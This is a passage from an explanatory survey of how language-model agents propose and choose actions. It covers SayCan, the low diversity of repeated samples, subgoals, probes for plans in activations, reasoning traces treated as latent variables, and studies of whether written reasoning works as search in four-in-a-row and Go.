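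In a mock kitchen, human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84 per cent of 101 instructions. Without the estimates of each skill's chance of success, that fell to 67 per cent. The difference was largest for the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where 64 per cent of plans were judged correct with the estimates and 18 per cent without them. Ahn and colleagues also let PaLM write a plan freely, then replaced each step with the listed skill closest in meaning. Raters judged 74 per cent of these plans correct. This method could not use the estimates, because free writing produces no probability for each skill to combine with them.

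A language model asked about the spill without the list might offer to call a cleaner or fetch a vacuum. The list excludes both, which is right for a robot that can do neither, but it would also exclude them if one were the best response.

### Why repeated samples resemble one another

Most agents can't work from a complete list of possible actions. The mail agent has only three tools, but its search terms can be any text, so the number of possible calls is unlimited. To get several candidates, a program usually runs the model several times on the same prompt.

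With the probabilities from the flight episode (0.90 for search_mail, 0.08 for read_calendar and 0.02 for ask_user), five samples have a 59 per cent chance of all being search_mail and only a 34 per cent chance of including read_calendar. If the program instead rejected any tool already proposed, the probability of read_calendar coming next after a first proposal of search_mail would be 0.08/0.10, or 80 per cent. Three accepted proposals would always cover all three tools.

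A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. Li and Tao (2026), in *LiTS*, explain that this often fails because a search needs different actions, and many different sequences of tokens amount to the same action. *Agent Alpha* (2026) gives the example of an agent operating a computer, where clicks at the coordinates (300, 450) and (300, 452) press the same button.

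Li and Tao tested this on crosswords with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their program raised the temperature from 0.8 to as much as 1.2 whenever it detected a duplicate, but 81.1 per cent of the proposals from 127 model calls were duplicates. The search completed none of 30 puzzles, even though it scored candidates against the true answers, so bad evaluation can't have caused the failure. In Blocksworld, the same software avoided the problem by listing the legal moves and adding ones the model had not proposed.

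*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) gives an argument for removing duplicates. If exactly one of N kinds of action is right, and nothing indicates which, then testing j different kinds finds it with probability j/N. With ten kinds and five tests, that is 50 per cent. Five random draws that may repeat would find it 41 per cent of the time, and a sampler that strongly favours some kinds would usually cover even fewer. The actions a real model favours are often better than chance, so its first proposal is more likely to be right than this argument implies. Testing the same proposal again is still a waste if the test always returns the same result.

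Programs can also prompt directly for varied actions. *WebOperator* (2025) prompts a web agent to propose actions that differ in meaning, and offers it only the types of action that the current page allows. For example, the agent can go back only if there is an earlier page.

### How much do an agent's attempts vary?

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, measured how much a model's moves vary in four versions of tic-tac-toe. They drew eight samples for each of 200 positions per game from Qwen3-8B and versions of it with further training, both with and without written reasoning. They measured variety with entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the share of samples with move a. Entropy is 0 when every sample has the same move.

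Reasoning lowered the entropy of the model's move choices in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model hardly varied its move with or without it. Accuracy rose substantially only in the standard game, so the loss of variety did not always come with much better moves. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model begins with a slight preference and that its written reasoning reinforces that preference, even between equally good moves. Models trained on one best move per position also varied their moves less than models trained on all the best moves.

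Coding agents repeat themselves across whole attempts. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), five independent attempts at a bug changed many of the same files. The overlap was substantial even for bugs where all five attempts failed, so it may not just reflect the agent repeatedly finding the right place. Mohsin and colleagues found that eight samples edited about 2.0 different locations per bug, compared with 1.10 when the agent instead spent about four rounds checking and revising its own repair.

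The pattern extends to other tasks. *Align While Search* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for objects in a simulated household, with a new layout and target in each run. Only 21 per cent of its action sequences were distinct. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), doubling the samples from 32 to 64 proved no additional theorems.

Counting different texts can overstate how varied the candidate actions are. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studied agents that edit code in automated research. Edits made with one framework scored higher for surface diversity than edits made with another (0.74 against 0.66), partly because they covered more text, but the underlying mechanisms were about equally varied in both.

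Varying the instructions can widen the range of candidate actions. When Mohsin and colleagues started each of eight attempts with a different approach to repair, at least one attempt fixed the bug in 305 of 500 cases. An agent in ordinary use would still have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

### How subgoals narrow the options

On longer tasks, an agent often proposes subgoals before it proposes actions. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) describes this as planning on two levels. The upper level splits the task into subgoals. The lower level turns each subgoal into a sequence of concrete actions, and the full plan joins these sequences. No single tool carries out an abstract subgoal such as "find the booking", so the lower level has to turn it into a call with particular search terms.

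Cao and colleagues also classify planners by when they use observations. An open-loop planner chooses the whole sequence of actions from the initial state s₀, by maximising p(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ | s₀). A closed-loop planner chooses each action after seeing all the states so far, by maximising p(aᵢ | s₀, …, sᵢ), so it can replan when something unexpected happens.

SayCan falls in between. It estimates the chances of success at every step, but its language model gets no feedback on whether the last skill worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" among the completed steps. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, adds reports of whether each skill succeeded, descriptions of the scene and human comments to the prompt.

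Replanning doesn't help if a bad subgoal appears to succeed. Suppose the airline has moved Friday's flight and a colleague has put the new time in the user's calendar. The mail agent might proceed as follows.

1. Before acting, the model splits the task into two subgoals: find the booking confirmation, then report the departure time in it.
2. For the first subgoal, it proposes several calls. All of them are mail searches, because a calendar is an unlikely place for a booking confirmation.
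3. The search returns the original e-mail, with a departure time of 14:10.
4. The model compares this result with its plan. It has found the confirmation, so it sees no reason to replan and reports the wrong time.

The agent never considered the right action, read_calendar. If its first subgoal had been "find the latest departure time", reading the calendar would have been an obvious candidate.

Sampling more actions under the same subgoal is a poor way to find an action that the subgoal makes unlikely. Suppose the model writes "find the booking confirmation" 90 per cent of the time and "find the latest departure time" 10 per cent of the time. It then calls read_calendar in 1 per cent of cases under the first subgoal and in 50 per cent under the second. If the first subgoal is already in the context, twenty samples have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one call to read_calendar,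 compared with 70 per cent for twenty fresh starts that each sample a new subgoal.

*SWE-Replay* (2026) reports a case in which repeated attempts to fix a bug kept returning to message.py, although the fault was in utils.py. The attempts in effect shared the subgoal of repairing the wrong file, and making more attempts didn't help. The paper's method, which visits rarely explored files more often, found the fault.

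Spreading attempts across more locations doesn't by itself fix more bugs. Mohsin and colleagues tested one version of their agent that looked for several possible locations from the outset. It edited an average of 2.46 locations per bug and fixed 42.0 per cent of 500 bugs. Another version, which ruled out a location only after a repair there had failed, edited 1.86 locations per bug and fixed 45.0 per cent. Using feedback gave only a small advantage here, since independent retries fixed 44.2 per cent.

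Some subgoals seem to come from learned associations rather than from the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from other material that keys matter in games.

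### Plans in the activations

The candidates and subgoals above are all text, but a model might also hold candidates in its activations before it writes about them. Anthropic looked for these in 2025 by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the activations into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a recognisable word or idea. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

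When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Adding a feature for "green" made the model end the line with that word, although it didn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the added word 70 per cent of the time. The candidates therefore influenced the line, at least when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean either that the model doesn't always plan or that their method missed some plans.

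Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the plan?* that the Anthropic evidence consists of a few examples from one proprietary model. They steered the activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a line about joy that would "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the earlier words had changed to suit the new rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending again. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme in unsteered lines.

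Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations may simply make the model continue as if the line had ended in another word. The experiment shows that the required rhyme affects the words before the rhyming word, but not that every model has picked that word in advance.

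Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information that probes can find at a line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from that position. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63 per cent of the lines to the other rhyme. In every other model it had almost no effect, because the models kept using the rhyme word itself. The information that probes found at the line break therefore played little or no part in those models' output.

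To look for plans in their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next ten moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, taken either just before the model began reasoning or just after it finished. The probe predicted all ten moves at once, so it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions.

The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it, where guessing would give 25 per cent. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, though it got every move right in only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the overall route towards the immediate move. Consistent with this, the accuracy of a second probe, which reconstructed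 the maze square by square, fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it.

The evidence for longer plans is weak. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but beating it is easy because real routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. A low score may also reflect the limits of the probe, which missed a third of the next moves even after the reasoning, when the model's choice was almost certain. When the researchers copied in activations from runs with a different maze, the model's moves changed only if they replaced all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the move. Replacing single layers at the positions where the probes had read the plan had no effect.

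## What does it mean to treat the choice of action as inference?

When asked about Friday's flight, the mail agent might have made a different tool call if it had begun its trace with the calendar. Inference means working out the probability of something unknown from what is known. Treating the choice of action as inference makes the trace a latent variable, which means that the calculation averages over the traces the agent could have written, including those it didn't write.

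### Averaging over traces

Let x be the situation, z the trace and a the action. The overall probability of the action is

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(a | x, z),

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. Suppose the mail agent has only two lines of reasoning. With probability 0.7 it reasons that the airline's confirmation will have the exact time, and then calls search_mail with probability 0.9. With probability 0.3 it reasons that the calendar is quicker to check, and then calls search_mail with probability 0.2. Otherwise it calls read_calendar. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of each combination.

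| Line of reasoning | search_mail | read_calendar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confirmation has the exact time | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| The calendar is quicker to check | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The agent calls search_mail with probability 0.69. Someone who sees this call but not the reasoning behind it can infer that the agent probably reasoned about the confirmation. The posterior probability of that line of reasoning, p(z | x, a), is 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. After a call to read_calendar, it would be 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23.

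*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) describes chain-of-thought methods in general as latent-variable models of this kind. Nobody can calculate the sum for real traces, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10⁹⁴⁰ different traces of 200 tokens.

The log of a single run can also make the agent look more committed to a tool than it is, for example if the log shows the trace about the confirmation, which ends with a probability of 0.9 for search_mail.

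### Why the total differs from an immediate answer

p(a | x) is a sum over the traces the model might write, which makes it different from the probability that the model would choose the action if it didn't reason. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates the two. A model that has to answer at once has no trace in its context. Its answer corresponds at most to the term for an empty trace, which a reasoning model almost never writes by itself. The mail agent might call search_mail 40 per cent of the time when it skips the reasoning, and the formula doesn't connect that figure to the 69 per cent.

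The 40 per cent figure comes from forcing the agent to answer with an empty trace. The gap between this and the 69 per cent with reasoning shows that reasoning changes the agent's overall tendency. Even if both figures were 69 per cent, the trace could matter a great deal, because the probability would still be 0.9 after one line of reasoning and 0.2 after the other.

### Voting as an estimate of the sum

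We can estimate the sum by running the agent many times. Each run samples a trace according to its probability given x, and then an action given that trace. If we ignore the traces, the actions are samples from p(a | x), so the share of actions that call search_mail approaches 0.69 as the number of runs grows.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this to choose answers. They sampled 40 traces per question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K was 56.5 per cent with a single trace, built by taking the most likely token at each step, and 74.4 per cent with self-consistency.

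Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole output, but accuracy was only 59.9 per cent. The latent-variable formula suggests that this weighting may fail because it counts probability twice, since likely traces already appear more often in the sample. When they adjusted the weights for length, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy returned to 74.1 per cent.

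Forty samples would give a rough estimate for the mail agent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies this estimation error as the main weakness of voting.

Agreement across traces shows which answer the model tends to give, and more samples don't help if that answer is wrong. *Slim-SC* (2025) explains that voting needs the right answer to be more probable than each wrong one, but not more probable than all of them together. A right answer with probability 0.40 will usually win a large vote against wrong answers with 0.35 and 0.25. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, gives an example where voting fails. Firefighters have raised $2,100 of a $6,300 goal in three hours, and the question is how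 many hours they need in total. The right answer is 9, but a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered 6, the number of hours remaining, in all 32 samples.

Voting also requires answers to match exactly, so two calls to search_mail with slightly different search terms would split the vote. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) avoids this by sampling several traces and then generating one answer, favouring tokens that are likely after several of the traces. The method approximates drawing from p(a | x) raised to a power K and rescaled. With K = 2, the mail agent's probability of 0.69 becomes 0.83. As K grows, the method becomes more likely to choose the answer that would win a very large vote.

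They contrast this with methods that favour the most likely combination of trace and answer. Suppose five traces with probability 0.14 each always lead to search_mail, while one trace with probability 0.30 always leads to read_calendar. These methods would favour read_calendar because it follows the single most likely trace, even though the agent calls search_mail 70 per cent of the time.

### Training on traces that led to the right answer

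The backward calculation also gives a recipe for training. Suppose search_mail is the right action and a developer wants to make it more likely. Phan and colleagues derive the direction in which to adjust the network, for the case where the trace itself ends with the answer:

∇ log p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x, a) · ∇ log p(z | x).

The developer should collect traces in proportion to their posterior probability given the right answer, and train the model to write them more often. For the mail agent, 91 per cent of those traces would be about the confirmation. If the model learned to write the two lines of reasoning in these proportions and nothing else changed, the probability of search_mail would rise from 0.69 to 0.84. A second round of collection and training would raise it to 0.89, and the agent would then reason about the confirmation 98 per cent of the time.

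The simplest way to collect such traces is to run the model and keep the traces that lead to the right answer. This is slow for hard questions, since an answer that the model reaches 1 per cent of the time takes 100 attempts on average. Phan and colleagues therefore store one trace for each question. Each time the question comes up, the model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one only if its answer is right. The model can then keep training on a hard question even when its latest attempt fails. On GSM8K, this method worked better than training on reasoning written by people.

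Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trained a model to sample directly from the posterior. They used generative flow networks, a training method that makes a model produce each sequence with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make it produce only a few high-reward sequences. They compared the two methods by training a model to produce random integers up to 100. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to give valid numbers but still produced some much more often than others, while their method made the numbers almost equally common. The method should also preserve the less common routes to a right answer when it is applied to traces.

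Zhou, Liu and colleagues use a variational approach, in which a second model q learns to approximate the posterior. This model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a trace leading to it. It provides a lower bound on the quantity that training should increase:

log p(a | x) ≥ E_q[log p(a | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z | x)).

The first term is high when the traces from q make the right answer likely. The second term subtracts a penalty for traces that the original model would rarely write. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. If q always wrote the trace about the confirmation, the bound would be log 0.9 + log 0.7 = log 0.63. The true value is log 0.69, and the bound reaches it only when q writes the two traces in their posterior proportions of 91 to 9.

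A model that is given the answer may copy it into the trace, so Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained q with a different objective that makes this less likely. With Qwen3-4B, their method averaged 55.7 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, and 48.2 per cent when they removed the hint.

They also show that several common training methods push traces towards the same posterior. These include fine-tuning on successful samples and GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. Both give more weight to questions the model already answers well, so a question it gets right 90 per cent of the time counts nine times as much as one it gets right 10 per cent of the time.

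In all of these methods, the posterior weight of a trace depends on how likely the model was to write it and how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Whether the argument is sound matters only if it affects one of these probabilities. A confused trace therefore gets the same weight as a careful one if the model was equally likely to write either and both are equally likely to lead to the right answer.

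### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour π₀. The training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

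π*(z, a | x) = π₀(z, a | x) · exp(r / β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and the reward acts as evidence about which outputs are good.

Suppose search_mail earns a reward of 1 and read_calendar earns 0. The best policy calls search_mail 86 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 94 per cent when β = 0.5. Because the reward depends only on the call, the traces that precede search_mail stay in a ratio of 91 to 9 at every value of β. As β approaches zero, the wrong calls disappear, leaving only these traces, so the best policy approaches the posterior from the previous section.

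With no penalty, any mixture of traces that always ends in search_mail earns the full reward, so the model may end up producing only one of those traces. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this kind of collapse is built into plain reward maximisation, even with a perfect reward.

The equivalence has limits because it describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach, and because some developers leave the penalty out. Korman, for example, set it to zero when training with GRPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on training settings and doesn't explain some regularities observed in training.

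If the best policy is a posterior, a program can try to sample from it without changing the model. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agentic Monte Carlo* for agents whose weights they can't access. Their program runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel, and a separate model estimates how much more reward each copy will earn. At chosen steps, the program randomly draws a new set of 15 from the current runs, with probabilities based on these estimates, so promising runs tend to be duplicated and weak ones dropped.

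In the crafting game TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.85 with this method, compared with 0.73 for the best of 15 independent runs. With the stronger GPT-5.1, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's runs were too similar for the estimating model to learn to tell apart, and that the program therefore discarded some good ones.

### Two orders that give the same record

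Probability theory allows us to split the same joint distribution in two ways:

p(z | x) · p(a | x, z) = p(a | x) · p(z | x, a).

The left side describes an agent that thinks and then acts, and the right side describes one that chooses an action and then writes a trace to suit it. Suppose the second agent picks search_mail with probability 0.69, then writes about the confirmation 91 per cent of the time and the calendar 9 per cent. When it picks read_calendar, it writes about the confirmation 23 per cent of the time and the calendar 77 per cent. If it also shows its trace before its action, its logs will contain the same four combinations of trace and action as the first agent's, in the same proportions. Even with unlimited logs, someone who reads nothing else can't tell the two agents apart.

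A language model can't work exactly like the second agent. Given the same prompt, its activations before the first word of the trace are the same in every run, apart from rounding differences. So it can't have settled on search_mail in 69 runs and read_calendar in 31 before writing anything. The difference must come from the tokens the program samples.

However, the first few words might be enough to determine the choice. If "The airline's" makes the network more likely to choose the mail and "The calendar" makes it more likely to choose the calendar, the sentences that follow may only justify the choice. In ordinary logs, the opening and the later argument nearly always agree, so it is hard to tell which one the action depends on. To find out, a researcher has to create combinations that the model rarely writes, such as an opening about the airline followed by an argument for the calendar.

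Logs from many different situations create another problem, because their traces could match the actions perfectly without influencing any of them. A question about a flight might determine the call to search_mail, and a question about a dentist's appointment might determine a call to read_calendar, before the agent writes its trace.

Experiments with probes suggest that both patterns occur. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode a tool-calling decision before the first reasoning token. In *Why2Speak* (2026), however, the signal for a decision on whether to intervene appeared only late in the trace.

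Developers can also deliberately train a model to use both orders. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write the thoughts behind a passage either before or after the passage. They chose the order for each training example by coin flip and used a tag to show the model which order to use.

Korman's method uses reasoning worked backward from a solution to train a model to reason forward. One puzzle asked for 244 from the numbers 75, 7, 7 and 4, and the model failed it 32 times out of 32. A second model, which was given the solution, wrote a trace that began by dividing 244 by 4 to get 61. After training on such traces, the first model solved the puzzle without being given the answer, and it began with the same division. Its trace reads as if it had discovered the strategy, although it learned the strategy from traces written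 with the solution already known. The new trace may still help produce the answer, since the model now needs these steps to reach it. We therefore can't tell what a model's reasoning does when it acts just from how the model learned to reason that way.

The two sides of the equation are equal, but one can be much harder to compute than the other. To choose an action before reasoning, an agent needs to compute p(a | x) without going through the traces. A single forward pass may be able to do this when the choice is between two familiar tools, but not when it requires a long multiplication.

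The equation also applies only within one distribution, and systems trained in different orders usually learn different distributions. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained models for driving and robot control in both orders, and those that acted first and explained afterwards performed better. They caution that this comparison can't isolate where the decision forms, because the training differed as well as the order. In a more direct test, they replaced a think-first model's trace with a wrong one, which cut its navigation score from 72 to 12 per cent.

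### Does the network compute these probabilities?

The latent-variable formula holds for any system that produces a trace and an action, including one that draws ready-made pairs from a table. Every possible log is consistent with the formula, so its fit to an agent's behaviour is no evidence about how the network works. The formula also holds when the trace isn't reasoning in words, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) applies it to sequences of specially added tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language.

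The claim about training with a penalty is easier to test, because it predicts particular numbers, such as the 86 per cent for the mail agent with β = 1. But an agent could match those numbers without its network weighing a prior against evidence each time it acts. The weighing could have happened entirely during training, leaving a network that simply writes about the confirmation more often.

Hwang and colleagues' program performs inference explicitly, storing a weight for each run, and changing the weights changes which runs are likely to survive. To show that a network does something similar internally, researchers would need to find activations that encode how probable or valuable the alternatives are, then show that changing those activations alters the action as the theory predicts. A later section covers attempts to find such beliefs and values in agents that navigate grid worlds.

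## Does written reasoning that looks like search work as search?

When a reasoning model chooses a move in a game, its trace often reads like a tree search. The model writes down a move and a possible reply from the opponent, then drops that move and tries another. An external search program has a fixed rule for turning the options into a choice, but a trace doesn't, so the model may or may not choose by comparing the futures it describes. To find out, researchers have to rebuild the tree from the text and test whether the choice depends on it.

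### Search trees from four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from models' written reasoning about the board game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game is probably rarer than chess in training data, so models can rely less on remembered positions.

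Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games. Commercial systems such as GPT-5 returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 converted each of these 14 models' 9,696 traces into a tree of the moves the model explicitly considered. A person also made trees for 140 of the traces. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6 per cent of these cases and was identical in 75 per cent. The mismatches typically involved a single move.

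Chen and colleagues counted depth in single moves by either player. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across the models, with a mean of 1.78, so most models seldom looked past the opponent's first reply. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred depth from people's choices rather than from written reasoning, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

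Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, wrote larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The advantage seemed to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. In a regression on breadth and depth, the coefficient for breadth was 0.075, while the coefficient for depth was −0.015 and indistinguishable from zero. The regression could easily have missed a modest effect of depth, because it included so few models and because breadth and depth tended to rise together.

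### Minimax and a rule that looks one move ahead

The standard way to choose a move from a tree in a two-player game is minimax backup. The player scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works back to the current position. At each of the opponent's turns, the player passes the lowest score up the tree, because the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the player. At each of the player's turns, the highest score is passed up. Suppose a model has considered two moves and two replies to each (the numbers are invented).

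| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 and 2 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Move A looks better at first, but one of the replies to it is damaging, so minimax chooses B. The rival rule, which Chen and colleagues call myopic, scores only the position right after the player's own move, so it chooses A.

The researchers gave both rules the same scoring function to see which rule described the models better. The function counts patterns such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces, and its weights could differ between models. The researchers converted each move's value, V, into a probability with P(move) = exp(V) / Σ exp(V). In the example, minimax gives B a probability of 95 per cent, and the myopic rule gives A a probability of 73 per cent.

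The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough usable data. When the rules disagreed and one of them was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. Earlier work on people playing the same game had found the opposite. Chen and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the two rules,

V = (1 − γ) · (immediate score) + γ · (value from deeper moves),

where γ = 0 gives the myopic rule and γ = 1 gives minimax. The best γ was close to zero for every model.

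The scoring function might have caused this result, because its patterns came from research on human players. With 15 more general features, the myopic rule still fitted every model better than minimax, but γ was now 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example, B overtakes A once γ exceeds 0.25, so a weight of 0.44 could change some moves.

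The comparison may also put minimax at a disadvantage, because the traces rarely include the opponent's replies. In the 140 hand-checked traces, the models considered 800 first moves but only 186 replies. Minimax therefore often compares a position where the opponent has just replied with one where the opponent has yet to reply. The scoring function adjusts for whose turn it is, but perhaps not enough.

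The myopic rule also accounts for the opponent's threats on the board after the player's move. It can therefore reject a move that leaves the opponent with three in a row, even though it doesn't work through the opponent's reply. Models that gave these threats more weight won more games.

### Cutting branches out of the trace

A rule can predict choices well even if the trace didn't cause them, so Chen and colleagues cut paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 had labelled every paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and how far ahead it looked. The researchers always cut the final decision so that the model couldn't copy it. The table gives the percentage of turns in which each model changed its move.

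| Further cuts | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| All but paragraphs about the model's own first move | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| As above, but keeping paragraphs about the opponent's reply | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Cutting only the final decision from the written reasoning changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. The branch of text about the chosen move clearly influenced the choice, but restoring just its shallow paragraphs undid nearly all the effect of cutting it. Even without the branch, the models picked the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of turns, so they could often reach it again from the board and the remaining text.

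Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect on the choice, but their test could miss an indirect effect. The model might work through several replies and then write a verdict such as "this move looks strong". Because that verdict mentions only the candidate move, restoring the shallow paragraphs would restore it too. The experiment shows only that the model didn't need to reread the deeper analysis once the rest of the branch was there, not that the analysis had no influence on what it wrote next.

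### Where the effort goes in Go problems

Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, studied search in Go problems where the solver must find the one local move that saves or kills a group of stones. They gave the models each of 600 problems in two forms, one with four possible first moves to choose from and one with no options. The table shows the percentage of correct first moves for the models and for two programs limited to 200 simulations or visits per problem. One program was a plain Monte Carlo tree search, and the other was KataGo, a strong Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search.

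| Solver | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Monte Carlo search | 33.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| KataGo | 97.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 43.0 |

Finding the right candidate was a large part of the difficulty, as it was for the bug-repairing agent in an earlier section. Gemini did better than KataGo on easy problems without options but much worse on hard ones. Judging the candidates was also difficult. On medium problems with four options, the seven open models scored between 22 and 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

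Bai and colleagues also turned the traces into trees and scored each for search efficiency. Half the score depends on how little of the tree follows wrong first moves, and the other half on how early the right move appears. On easy problems, Kimi's score fell from 39.9 with options to 26.4 without them. Its traces were about five levels deep at every difficulty, so it didn't look further ahead on harder problems.

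Bai and colleagues found that search efficiency correlated with accuracy, and they take this as evidence that stronger models organise their search better. But they calculate the efficiency score using the right answer, so a model that recognised the right move at once and then wrote three paragraphs arguing for it would score well without having searched. Bai and colleagues also didn't edit the traces, as Chen and colleagues did, to see whether the model's choice changed. For Gemini, they had only summaries of the traces.

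Inspection of the failed attempts points to more basic problems. Models misread coordinates, lost track of the stones, or failed to check the opponent's best reply. Even a well-organised search tree can lead to a bad move if it starts from the wrong position.

### Traces that follow a search procedure

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, set three conditions for a trace to count as systematic search. Each step must be possible from the state before it, the trace must reach a solution, and every state must help to find a solution or rule out an alternative. They found that reasoning models often break these conditions. In one Game of 24 problem, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19. On the same numbers, QwQ-32B repeated a loop about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

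Such a model can still do well on easy problems. Consider a tree with two branches at every decision, where d is its depth, m is the number of solutions and q is the chance that the model does not skip a branch it needs. Lu and colleagues give the chance of finding a solution as

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at depth 20 but only 57 per cent at depth 50. With one solution, it succeeds only 38 per cent of the time at depth 20. A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions could therefore make careless search look reliable.

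Developers can train models to write more systematic searches. A common test is Countdown, in which a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10, written in a format called Stream of Search.

1. The trace begins with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. These can make 13 or 7, so the branch fails.
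2. It returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These make 11 or 1, so this branch fails too.
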